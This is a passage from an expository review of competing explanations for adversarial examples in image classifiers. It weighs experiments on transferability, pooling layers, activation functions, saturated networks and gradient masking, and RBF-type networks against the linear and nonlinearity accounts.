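A better test is to move backwards along the gradient. In a linear two-class model, if a change makes the correct class less likely, the reverse change makes it more likely, however large it is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried this with a photograph of an anemone fish and five ImageNet classifiers. Moving the photograph in the direction that should have favoured the correct label produced a wrong label after a much smaller change than moving it in a random direction. They attributed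 this to the nonlinearity of the loss, whose gradient changes sharply over larger distances. The classifiers had usable gradients at the photograph, but they were not linear over the whole distance tested.

### Broad regions rather than fine pockets

The evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets is stronger, because it only has to show that wrong labels persist over a region. Goodfellow and colleagues saw them persist along a single line for each image. If the linear account is right, the region should be much broader, since any change with a positive dot product with the loss gradient will raise the loss if it is large enough.

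Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested random directions instead. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to each image 100 times, at several strengths. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial change to get completely away from the wrong labels. This effect was clearest for OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier. The adversarial images therefore lie in regions rather than at isolated points, but they were less stable under noise than the correctly classified originals.

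In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a contiguous subspace of about 25 dimensions, and found that two models share a significant part of it. Adversarial examples confined to tiny, scattered pockets would not produce this result.

Small pockets can still occur. In a two-dimensional slice around the anemone fish image, Liu and colleagues found a small hole in the region that VGG-16, one of their five classifiers, labelled correctly. The other four had no such hole, so examples inside it would not fool them. Fine pockets therefore describe some adversarial examples, but not the large regions that most of these experiments found. The attack experiments weakened the pocket explanation more than the other rival explanations, but they do not refute the wider nonlinearity account, because broad regions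 are compatible with a sharply curved boundary.

### Ensembles and generative models

Goodfellow and colleagues also considered whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks might remove. They trained an ensemble of twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with a different random seed. An FGSM attack on the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 caused a 91.1% error rate. When they attacked only one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the resulting examples.

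The second figure is more informative because one network is a small part of an ensemble of twelve. The ensemble could fail this often only if its other members were sensitive to much the same changes, which random quirks of individual networks cannot explain. But all twelve networks had the same architecture and training set, and they would also share errors if they had learned the same nonlinear function.

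The MP-DBM, a generative model, was also vulnerable. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST test images and 97.5% of attacked ones at ε = 0.25. A generative model learns what the images themselves look like as well as how to label them, so it might be expected to notice unusual inputs. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" acknowledges that some other kind of generative training might still help.

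### Whether models make the same mistakes

Different models often agree on the wrong label for an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues thought extreme nonlinearity could not easily explain this, since highly nonlinear functions can be wrong in many different ways. They proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns similar weights even from different subsets of the data, so the networks would make similar mistakes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates the similarity between linear classifiers with two logistic regression models, trained on different subsets of MNIST threes and sevens, whose weights look alike.

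"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linear account with adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network. The examples that the network misclassified were then given to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. If the maxout network behaves much like a linear model, the softmax classifier should give the same wrong answers more often than the RBF network does.

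| | Softmax | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the maxout network's wrong label, all examples | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gives the maxout network's wrong label, only where it also errs | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The first row mostly reflects how often each model was wrong. Dividing it by the second row gives error rates on these examples of about 65% for the softmax classifier and about 29% for the RBF network. The second row removes this difference, and the softmax classifier still agrees with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network does.

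The gap supports the linear account, but it isn't clear how much agreement to expect without any linear behaviour. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%, but some digits look alike, and any reasonable model that misreads a 4 is more likely to call it a 9 than a 0. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has "a strong linear component", but resemblance between digits could also explain it. The two columns also describe different examples, because the two models failed on different images.

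They acknowledged that linear behaviour could not account for every error the maxout network made, or for every error that different models had in common. But a large part of the errors fitted their hypothesis, and they took linearity to be a major reason why models share them.

Larger image classifiers fit the proposal less well. Liu and colleagues compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet photographs. If the networks all resembled the same linear classifier, their gradients should point in similar directions, but for most images they were almost at right angles. Adversarial examples still transferred when the changes were large, averaging about 23 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The other networks classified only 5% to 39% of these examples correctly, while random noise caused far fewer errors. Changes below 2 steps could fool the network they were made for but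 transferred poorly.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, rarely transferred between networks. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples for one network, the others gave the intended label at most 4% of the time. Yet the networks' boundaries around the correct label lined up well in the slice of input space that Liu and colleagues plotted. The networks seem to be similar more in where inputs stop getting the correct label than in their linear weights.

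In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues repeated the comparison of wrong labels on three ten-class datasets. Like Goodfellow and colleagues, they found that a second network fooled by an example usually gave the same wrong label as the first. But on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, even two networks with the same architecture and starting weights gave different wrong labels for about 20% of targeted one-step examples. Larger changes to the images did not reduce such disagreements. Waseda and colleagues attribute both results to how the networks use features of the data, an explanation that does not depend on linearity.

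### RBF networks

If excessive linearity causes the problem, a strongly nonlinear model should do better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the shallow RBF network. In its simplest form, an RBF unit computes

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²),

where μ is the stored point and β sets how quickly the response fades. The output is 1 at μ and falls towards zero in every direction. A weighted sum, by contrast, keeps growing as the input moves along the weights.

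The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of test images altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25. Its average confidence was 1.2% on the images it got wrong and 60.6% on unaltered test images. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled.

By robust accuracy, the usual measure, the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, though this is much better than the maxout network's 89.4%. Even this advantage is uncertain, because a one-step attack such as FGSM may underestimate how often the RBF network can be fooled. FGSM relies on the slope staying useful over the whole step, and the slope of an RBF unit changes quickly. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not report an iterative attack on the RBF network.

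The low confidence depends partly on the output layer. Ten softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is always at least 10%. The RBF network can average 1.2% confidence only because it can give every class a low probability at once. This helps if a system can decline to answer, but it is separate from resisting a change of label.

Another of their experiments shows how much the output layer can affect the error rate. They gave several models 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network with a softmax output failed on 98.35% of the images. Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class reduced this to 68%. Softmax regression failed on 59.8%, and the RBF network failed on none.

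The RBF result fits the idea that linear models become overconfident far from their training data. But softmax regression, the most linear model in the comparison, did better than either maxout network, so the errors do not simply increase with linearity. Noise images are also far from real digits, so this experiment tests extrapolation, not sensitivity to small changes.

Shallow RBF networks cannot replace ordinary classifiers, because they do not generalise well. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried to train deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its own training images. The researchers hoped better optimisation methods would eventually make such models trainable.

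The failure fits their view that nonlinear models are hard to train, but it left the main prediction untested, because a model that cannot fit its training data provides little evidence about whether an accurate one would resist attacks. To confirm the prediction, they needed a deep, strongly nonlinear network that was both accurate and hard to fool. By 2016 Goodfellow was less optimistic about changing the units. A slide in Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, lists "various non-linear units" among failed defences.

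### How the linear account spread

The linear account gave other researchers a simple formula and a fast attack, FGSM, that they could use immediately. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, credits the account with leading to more efficient ways of generating adversarial examples. That made the account useful, but FGSM would work just as well if networks had usable gradients for some reason other than linearity.

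Goodfellow also promoted the linear account outside the original paper. His KDnuggets article rejected both the nonlinearity account and the idea of small pockets. He lectured on the subject at Berkeley in 2016 and still blamed excessive linearity in his slides a year later (Goodfellow, 2017). Other teachers reused his material, including Arulraj (2019), who credits one of his lectures in the Georgia Tech slides *Adversarial Training*. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) rejected the comparison with the rational numbers, mainly because adversarial examples also affect models other than deep networks.

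Researchers never fully agreed on the linear account. Tabacof and Valle wrote in 2015 that the phenomenon "may be more complex" than linearity. The 2018 lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues present the linear account as "one hypothesis", and the 2020 survey reports that no explanation is universally accepted.

### Max-pooling in these experiments

The attack experiments barely tested max-pooling. Adversarial examples occurred in small MNIST models without it and in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which use it, but no one changed the pooling in either case while keeping the rest of the network the same. The maxout results don't test max-pooling either, because a maxout unit does not pool over neighbouring positions.

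Tabacof and Valle came closest to testing the effect of max-pooling. On MNIST they attacked logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and a convolutional network with two max-pooling layers. They concluded that logistic regression seemed no more susceptible than the convolutional network, which counts against a simple version of the linear account. But the convolutional network also had ReLUs, several trained layers and a much lower error rate on unaltered images (0.8% compared with about 7.5%). Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of max-pooling or produced what looked like one.

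## Experiments that replace max-pooling

The most direct way to test whether max-pooling makes networks vulnerable is to train the same network with different pooling layers and attack each version. No choice of pooling made a network safe, but in three studies average pooling raised robust accuracy, usually by a few percentage points. In two others, networks with max-pooling resisted attacks better than most alternatives.

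### Average pooling in image classifiers

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers and, after every second one, a layer that halves the height and width of the feature maps. They used three versions of this halving layer: 2 × 2 max-pooling, 2 × 2 average pooling, and a strided layer, which produces an output only at every second position in each direction. They trained 20 networks of each kind, and all three kinds were about equally accurate on unaltered images. The networks with average pooling were more robust than those with max-pooling or striding. They report these results only in a plot and don't state the attack budget, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with other studies.

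They had predicted this result from their theory of random weights. Because average pooling has fixed weights, here 1/4, each average-pooling layer halves the input gradient at the start of training, so three of them should make it eight times smaller. After training, however, the gradients of these networks were about ten times larger than at the start, and training had undone much, but not all, of the predicted benefit.

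Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds of pooling in adversarially trained networks, using max-norm budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy.

| Network | Attack | Max-pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | FGSM | 95.62% | 95.72% |
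| | PGD, 40 steps | 89.33% | 91.56% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 81.98% | 87.48% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 50.46% | 51.64% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 45.69% | 47.09% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 57.63% | 59.92% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 51.65% | 52.59% |

Average pooling did better in every row, but by only about one to two points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST its advantage grew from 0.1 points under FGSM to 5.5 points under the longest attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have shown almost no difference. The standard WideResNet has only one pooling layer, at the end, so the last two rows are probably weak evidence about pooling between layers.

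Zheng and colleagues also counted how often an attack changes which entry a max-pooling layer copies. Under 40-step PGD on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the selected position changed in 40.9% of windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. The switching that the nonlinearity account requires is therefore common at this budget. But the count doesn't measure how much damage the switches do. If two entries are nearly equal, as they often are in the blank background of a digit, switching between them hardly changes the layer's output. The budget is also large, and random noise of the same size would cause some switches too.

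Some researchers blame adversarial vulnerability on the information max-pooling loses when it discards three of the four values in a 2 × 2 window. But average pooling also loses information, because the four values can't be recovered from their mean.

In their own diagnosis of an MNIST network, the vulnerability came mainly from layers not followed by max-pooling. For each layer, they trained a generator to turn the layer's output back into a picture of a digit, then gave it to the classifier. They measured vulnerability by the drop in accuracy from one layer to the next. In the ordinarily trained network, the first convolutional layer, which has no pooling, caused a drop of 47.4 points, while the two layers followed by max-pooling caused drops of 26.3 and 11.7 points. In the adversarially trained network, these two caused drops of only 1.1 and 1.3 points, less than the first convolutional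 layer (4.9) or the first fully connected layer (2.5).

### Pooling at the end of a network

Many classifiers reduce each final feature map to a single number just before computing the class scores. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, changed only this step. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They also varied the size of the final feature maps by changing how much the earlier layers shrink the image.

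| Final feature map | Unaltered images: average | Unaltered images: max | Under PGD: average | Under PGD: max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 78.53% | 79.36% | 49.05% | 47.30% |
| 4 × 4 (standard) | 82.56% | 81.49% | 53.50% | 53.29% |
| 8 × 8 | 84.13% | 81.12% | 55.37% | 52.87% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.65% | 78.59% | 54.96% | 50.17% |

In the standard network, the choice of pooling made almost no difference. With larger maps, average pooling did better than max-pooling both under attack and on unaltered images. At 8 × 8, its accuracy under attack was 2.5 points higher, but both versions kept about 65% of their original accuracy. Most of the gap therefore comes from max-pooling making the classifier less accurate in general.

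Xu and colleagues explain the advantage of average pooling with a theorem about random changes. If the values in a feature map change independently, with an expected change of zero, the changes largely cancel in the mean, and more completely in a larger map. But the largest single change tends to grow with the size of the map. An attacker's changes need not be independent, however, and averaging gives no protection when every value shifts the same way.

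### Replacing max-pooling with convolutions

Matoba and colleagues found that removing max-pooling usually made networks easier to fool. They replaced the four max-pooling layers in a small CIFAR-10 ResNet with 1 × 1 convolutions in one version and with convolutions as large as the original pooling windows in another. A third version used mostly strided convolutions. They trained each version three times and attacked it with FGSM.

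| Version | Parameters | Unaltered images | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 4.7 million | 94.5% | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Large convolutions | 10.2 million | 93.4% | 62.7% | 37.0% |
| Small convolutions | 5.3 million | 87.5% | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| Strided convolutions | 4.9 million | 89.2% | 54.9% | 29.5% |

The large convolutions matched max-pooling, but only with more than twice as many parameters. The other two versions did worse, partly because they were less accurate to begin with. At ε = 0.1, the network with max-pooling kept 66% of its original accuracy and the strided one kept 62%, a smaller gap than the seven points in the table.

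In a simpler CIFAR-10 network modelled on LeNet, the strided version did slightly better than max-pooling at ε = 0.1 (46.0% against 45.6%) but worse at ε = 0.3 (19.5% against 22.6%).

The values of ε are not on the usual scale, where pixels run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an attacker with ε = 1 could replace a digit with any other picture, yet the MNIST network with max-pooling still classified 98.3% of images correctly at ε = 1. The accuracies can therefore be compared with each other but not with results at the standard budgets. The experiment did not include average pooling, so it does not contradict the studies that favoured it. It conflicts only with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that max-pooling has no advantage over striding.

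### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, units send all-or-nothing pulses, as neurons do, instead of continuous values. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, swapped max-pooling for average pooling in three such networks. They used no adversarial training and attacked with seven-step PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 they found:

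| Network | Unaltered images: max | Unaltered images: average | Under PGD: max | Under PGD: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet18 | 73.78% | 75.76% | 34.33% | 25.72% |
| SEW-ResNet34 | 74.16% | 76.17% | 36.98% | 29.82% |
| SEW-ResNet50 | 73.34% | 75.28% | 40.55% | 33.29% |

Average pooling made these networks more accurate on unaltered images but lowered their accuracy under PGD by seven to nine points. The difference under FGSM was much smaller. On CIFAR-100, two of the three networks were slightly more accurate under FGSM with average pooling, although the paper's table marks these changes as decreases.

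Luu and Luu attribute the robustness of the max-pooling versions to sparse gradients. Max-pooling passes a gradient back only to the entry it copied, so an attack has fewer nonzero gradients to use.

That could also describe gradient masking. A pulse has no useful derivative, so researchers substitute a smooth function when they compute gradients, and PGD then uses these approximate gradients. The robust accuracies are also suspiciously high for undefended networks. On CIFAR-100, the max-pooling versions scored 13% to 16% under PGD, while an undefended spiking VGG-11 in an earlier study scored 0.02%.

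Luu and Luu acknowledge that masking may have influenced their benchmark results, and they call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients. They checked that the gradients had stable lengths, but a gradient of normal length can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. A better test would be to transfer adversarial examples from the average-pooling version to the max-pooling version. If the transferred examples fooled the max-pooling version much more often than direct attacks did, most of its extra robustness would not be real.

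### Why the results disagree

One-step attacks can make max-pooling look safer than it is. Suppose a window's two largest entries are 1.0 and 0.9, and an attacker wants to lower the maximum by 0.2. The initial gradient is nonzero only for the first entry. Lowering that entry by 0.2 in a single step reduces the output by only 0.1, because the second entry becomes the maximum. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can lower the second entry too. This may be why average pooling's advantage on MNIST appeared only under PGD, and it is a reason to doubt comparisons that use only FGSM, such as Matoba and colleagues'.

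Replacing a pooling layer can also change the number of parameters, the accuracy on unaltered images and the amount of downsampling. Downsampling alone can matter more than the type of pooling. When Xu and colleagues reduced downsampling in AlexNet and VGG16 but kept max-pooling, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.57% to 41.97% for AlexNet and from 43.28% to 48.61% for VGG16. Both gains are larger than any that Zheng and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 by changing the pooling.

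Another difference is aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one because a layer samples it too sparsely. Take a row of four equal values, all 1, and let an attacker alternately add and subtract 0.05:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| No downsampling | 1.05, 0.95, 1.05, 0.95 |
| Keep every second value | 1.05, 1.05 |
| Maximum of each pair | 1.05, 1.05 |
| Mean of each pair | 1, 1 |

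Keeping every second value turns the ripple into a uniform increase, which later layers can't distinguish from a real one. Max-pooling has the same effect here, but averaging removes the ripple. A strided convolution can avoid the problem if its filter smooths the input first, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn such a filter.

Experiments with random noise show a similar pattern. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, trained ResNet-50 on five image collections with three different pooling layers near the input. Nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one value from each window whatever its size, is linear, like average pooling, but does no smoothing. Accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise was:

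| Dataset | Max-pooling | Nearest-neighbour | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling did best on all five, though on birds the difference was within the variation between training runs. Nearest-neighbour pooling clearly beat max-pooling only on cars. Average pooling's advantage is partly statistical. If four equal values receive independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no bias, while their maximum is too high by about 1.03 on average. Kim and colleagues also prove that smoothing an image before shrinking it reduces the noise in each remaining pixel roughly with the square of the shrinking factor. These results concern random noise, so they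 make the aliasing explanation plausible but don't show that it accounts for resistance to attacks.

Neither simple account of adversarial examples explains the advantage of average pooling. The linear account gives no reason to expect replacing a nonlinear layer with a linear one to help. The nonlinearity account does predict an improvement, but it predicts one for striding too, which is also linear and did no better than max-pooling in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment. Average pooling differs from both striding and max-pooling in that it smooths its input.

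A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of taking a maximum from the effect of sampling too sparsely. In 2019 Richard Zhang proposed a form of max-pooling that takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then discards values. Comparing it with average pooling under strong attacks would show whether taking the maximum itself makes networks more vulnerable. None of the five experiments that compared pooling methods under attack included it.

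Another argument is that pooling of either kind makes networks vulnerable. Zhao and Li (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, altered images until the output of one chosen layer matched a target, such as that layer's output for an image of another class. They judged the attacks by the quality of the altered images, because nearly all the attacks succeed with enough steps. The attacks worked best when they targeted a pooling layer, less well for a ReLU layer and worst for a convolution. Zhao and Li argue that this is because pooling leaves fewer numbers to match. With 2 × 2 windows, the attacker has more pixel values to adjust than outputs to match unless the preceding convolution has at least four times as many filters as input channels. The number of outputs is the same for max-pooling and average pooling.

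### Networks without max-pooling

Adversarial examples don't require max-pooling. They were found in small fully connected networks in 2013, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found them in strided networks. WideResNets normally use strided convolutions to shrink their feature maps and average pooling at the end, rather than max-pooling. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey is a WideResNet, and AutoAttack still makes it misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

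Vision transformers cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly update every token using information from the others. They have no pooling between these updates, though many pool the tokens at the end. Xu and colleagues tested a small one, ViT-tiny, on CIFAR-10. With average pooling at the end, it classified 66.97% of unaltered images correctly and 34.15% under 20-step PGD. With max-pooling, the figures were 65.58% and 33.03%. Halving the width of the patches gives the final step four times as many tokens to pool. This widened the gap under attack, with accuracy at 36.12% for average pooling and 31.95% for max-pooling.

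*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a small change to a transformer's input can alter its pooled output. For n tokens of d numbers each, the bound is proportional to 1/√n for average pooling and to √min(n, d) for max-pooling, with the other factors the same. With 196 tokens of 768 numbers, a common size for photographs, the max-pooling bound is 196 times larger. ViT-tiny's robust accuracy differs only slightly between pooling methods, however, so such worst-case bounds reveal little about trained networks.

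### A model of the visual cortex at the front of a network

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) replaces the first stage of several image classifiers with a model of the primary visual cortex to make them more robust. This model stays fixed while the later layers are trained. Its filters detect stripes of various widths and orientations, chosen to match recordings from primates. Half of its channels imitate simple cells by applying a ReLU, and the other half imitate complex cells by using the energy model instead of a maximum. The model then adds random noise that grows with the strength of the signal, as it does in real neurons.

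In ResNet-50, the cortical model replaces the first convolution and the network's only max-pooling layer. On ImageNet, this replacement lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.6% to 71.7% and raised average accuracy under a set of PGD attacks from 16.4% to 51.1%. The allowed perturbations were small, at most 1/255 in the max norm, compared with the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

This doesn't show that max-pooling caused the original network's vulnerability, because the filters, the activation functions and the noise all changed at once. To separate their effects, Dapello and colleagues removed or altered parts of the model in a smaller network, ResNet18. They concluded that all the components contributed to robustness, and that the noise mattered most against adversarial attacks. Noise can also interfere with the gradients an attacker uses, so some of the gain could be gradient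 masking. But part of the gain remained when they trained a network with noise and switched the noise off for the test, which suggests that the later layers had learned to rely on more stable features.

A 2021 follow-up by Dapello and other colleagues, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, found that similar noise also made sound-recognition networks more robust. The complex-cell channels are strongly nonlinear, yet the networks containing them were harder to fool. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitating complex cells makes networks vulnerable.

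## Experiments that change the activation function

A deep network applies an activation function after almost every layer, so replacing that function changes the network's nonlinearity far more than replacing a few pooling layers does. The linear account predicts that more strongly nonlinear units should make a network harder to fool, and the nonlinearity account predicts the opposite. Goodfellow and colleagues could not test this properly because their deep, strongly nonlinear models failed to fit the training data. Later researchers trained accurate networks with strongly nonlinear units, and others made smaller changes to the ReLU in adversarially trained networks.

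### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from the linear account, in which networks are vulnerable because they sum many small inputs. They reasoned that a more switch-like network should resist attack. They took the idea from real neurons, whose branched input fibres add up only tens or hundreds of signals before responding in an all-or-nothing way.

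They kept the usual activation functions but trained the units to saturate, that is, to operate where the output hardly changes with the input. A sigmoid σ saturates when its output is near 0 or 1, and a ReLU saturates when its output is 0. They added a penalty to the training loss for each unit, based on its input z. For a ReLU the penalty was max(0, z), which is zero only when the unit is off. For a sigmoid it was the slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which approaches zero as the output nears 0 or 1.

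On MNIST, the saturated networks resisted FGSM even better than adversarially trained ones. The table gives their accuracy.

| Network | Training | Unaltered digits | FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Ordinary | 97.6% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 92.27% | 81.71% |
| | Saturating | 97.01% | 94.43% |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.41% |
| | Adversarial | 92.29% | 91.04% |
| | Saturating | 95.24% | 94.59% |
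| Convolutional | Ordinary | 99.35% | 5.62% |
| | Adversarial | 99.32% | 83.83% |
| | Saturating | 99.33% | 98.45% |

The convolutional network, which had two max-pooling layers, got the best score. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks on selected digits. In several cases they could not fool a saturated network even after 30 million gradient steps, and another optimiser, L-BFGS, failed in most cases after 1,000 steps.

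They attributed part of the protection to a linear effect. Saturated networks had a few large weights and many close to zero, and FGSM's effect on a weighted sum is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. For 784 weights with a combined ℓ2 length of 1, that sum is 28 if the weights are all equal (1/28 each), but 1 if only one of them is nonzero. Concentrating the weights in this way would protect a linear classifier too, so even if the gain in robustness was real, not all of it would have come from nonlinearity.

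### How saturation hides the gradient

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, reported that the protection probably came from rounding errors in the attack. The two-class digit model from earlier shows how this can happen. It gave a digit a score of 4, and an aligned change lowered the score to −5.8. Multiplying the model's weights and bias by ten turns these scores into 40 and −58. The boundary stays where it was, every image keeps its label, and the same change still fools the model. But an attacker can no longer compute that change in the usual way:

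1. The sigmoid of 40 is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the closest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer stores exactly 1.
2. The slope σ(1 − σ) then comes out as 1 × 0, which is exactly zero.
3. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along every path from the output to a pixel, so one zero wipes out the whole path. In a deep network, several tiny slopes multiplied together can also round to zero.
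4. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. An iterative attack that starts there also stays put.

The FGSM attack fails because the computed gradient is zero or consists of rounding errors. A small gradient alone would not stop it, because FGSM uses only the signs.

Brendel and Bethge found this pattern in a saturated sigmoid network that they trained themselves. More than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM changed nothing. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

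They avoided this problem by computing the gradient on a copy of the network with the input to each sigmoid multiplied by a small factor. In the digit example, a factor of 0.1 brings the score back to 4, where the slope is about 0.018 and the gradient has the correct signs. They then tested the original, saturated network on the resulting image. In the ReLU network the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the class scores instead. The table gives the accuracy of the saturated networks.

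| Saturated network | Unaltered digits | FGSM | FGSM with the corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

An ordinary sigmoid network kept only 2.5% accuracy under FGSM, so saturation had given no real protection. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and acknowledged that they could not be certain their attack would work on the original networks. But Nayebi and Ganguli's iterative attacks also followed the gradients of saturated networks, so the failure of those attacks doesn't rule out the same fault.

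The reproduced networks are evidence against a simple form of the linear account. A saturated network's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps, which makes the network about as far from linear as it can be. It was still easy to fool because the steps lay close to the images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) nevertheless lists saturated networks among the results that seem to support the linear account, and mentions Brendel and Bethge's objection separately.

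Masked gradients were common in other defences too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partly.

### Polynomial units

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, tested a different kind of strongly nonlinear network, called a dense associative memory, on MNIST. It learns 2,000 patterns and uses a weighted sum to score how well the image matches each one. It then raises positive scores to a power n and sets negative ones to zero. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains that one step of such a memory is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is roughly the derivative of this power. With n = 2, the activation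 function is a ReLU up to a constant factor, and with n = 30 it is proportional to x²⁹ for positive x.

Suppose two patterns match an image with strengths 1 and 0.9. A ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so both patterns count almost equally. The activation function x²⁹ turns them into 1 and about 0.05, so the stronger match almost entirely determines the result. A high power therefore works much like taking a maximum.

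Krotov and Hopfield trained versions with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, all with test errors between 1.4% and 1.8%. They attacked each version by repeatedly changing the image along the gradient towards the digit with the second-highest score, until the image crossed the decision boundary. The attack succeeded on about 99% of images for every version. It did not limit the size of the perturbation, so this figure doesn't show which version was most robust.

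At the boundary, the images for n = 2 and n = 3 resembled the original digit with some speckle added. The images for n = 30 looked like a blend of two digits, which a person might also find ambiguous. This suggests that the attacker had to make a larger and more meaningful change for n = 30, but Krotov and Hopfield did not report the sizes of the changes.

In their other main result, the n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the n = 2 and n = 3 networks. This protects only against transferred examples, because examples made on a high-power network still fool it, as *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) also notes.

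Krotov and Hopfield also put high-power activation functions into otherwise ordinary networks. These networks did better than ReLU networks but worse than the memory model. Krotov and Hopfield concluded that changing the activation function alone "is not enough", so other parts of their training method must have contributed.

### Deep RBF networks

The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in their original paper was shallow. de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to build the deep version they had hoped for. Each of its basic units computes

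exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

where w is a stored point and each uᵢ sets how much input i matters. The output is 1 at the stored point and depends on only one input at a time, the one with the largest scaled difference from w. Many small changes therefore cannot add up within a unit. With each u capped at 3, as in the main experiments, shifting every input by a small ε changes the output by at most about 2.6ε, however many inputs there are. (The paper's formula gives the square of this factor.) A ReLU unit's output can change by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The protection in de Alfaro's unit comes from a maximum, the same operation that Buckner's early account blamed.

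De Alfaro compared four-layer networks on MNIST, none of them adversarially trained. The iterated FGSM attack took ten steps, and the PGD attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

| Network | Unaltered digits | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% |
| RBF-type | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% |

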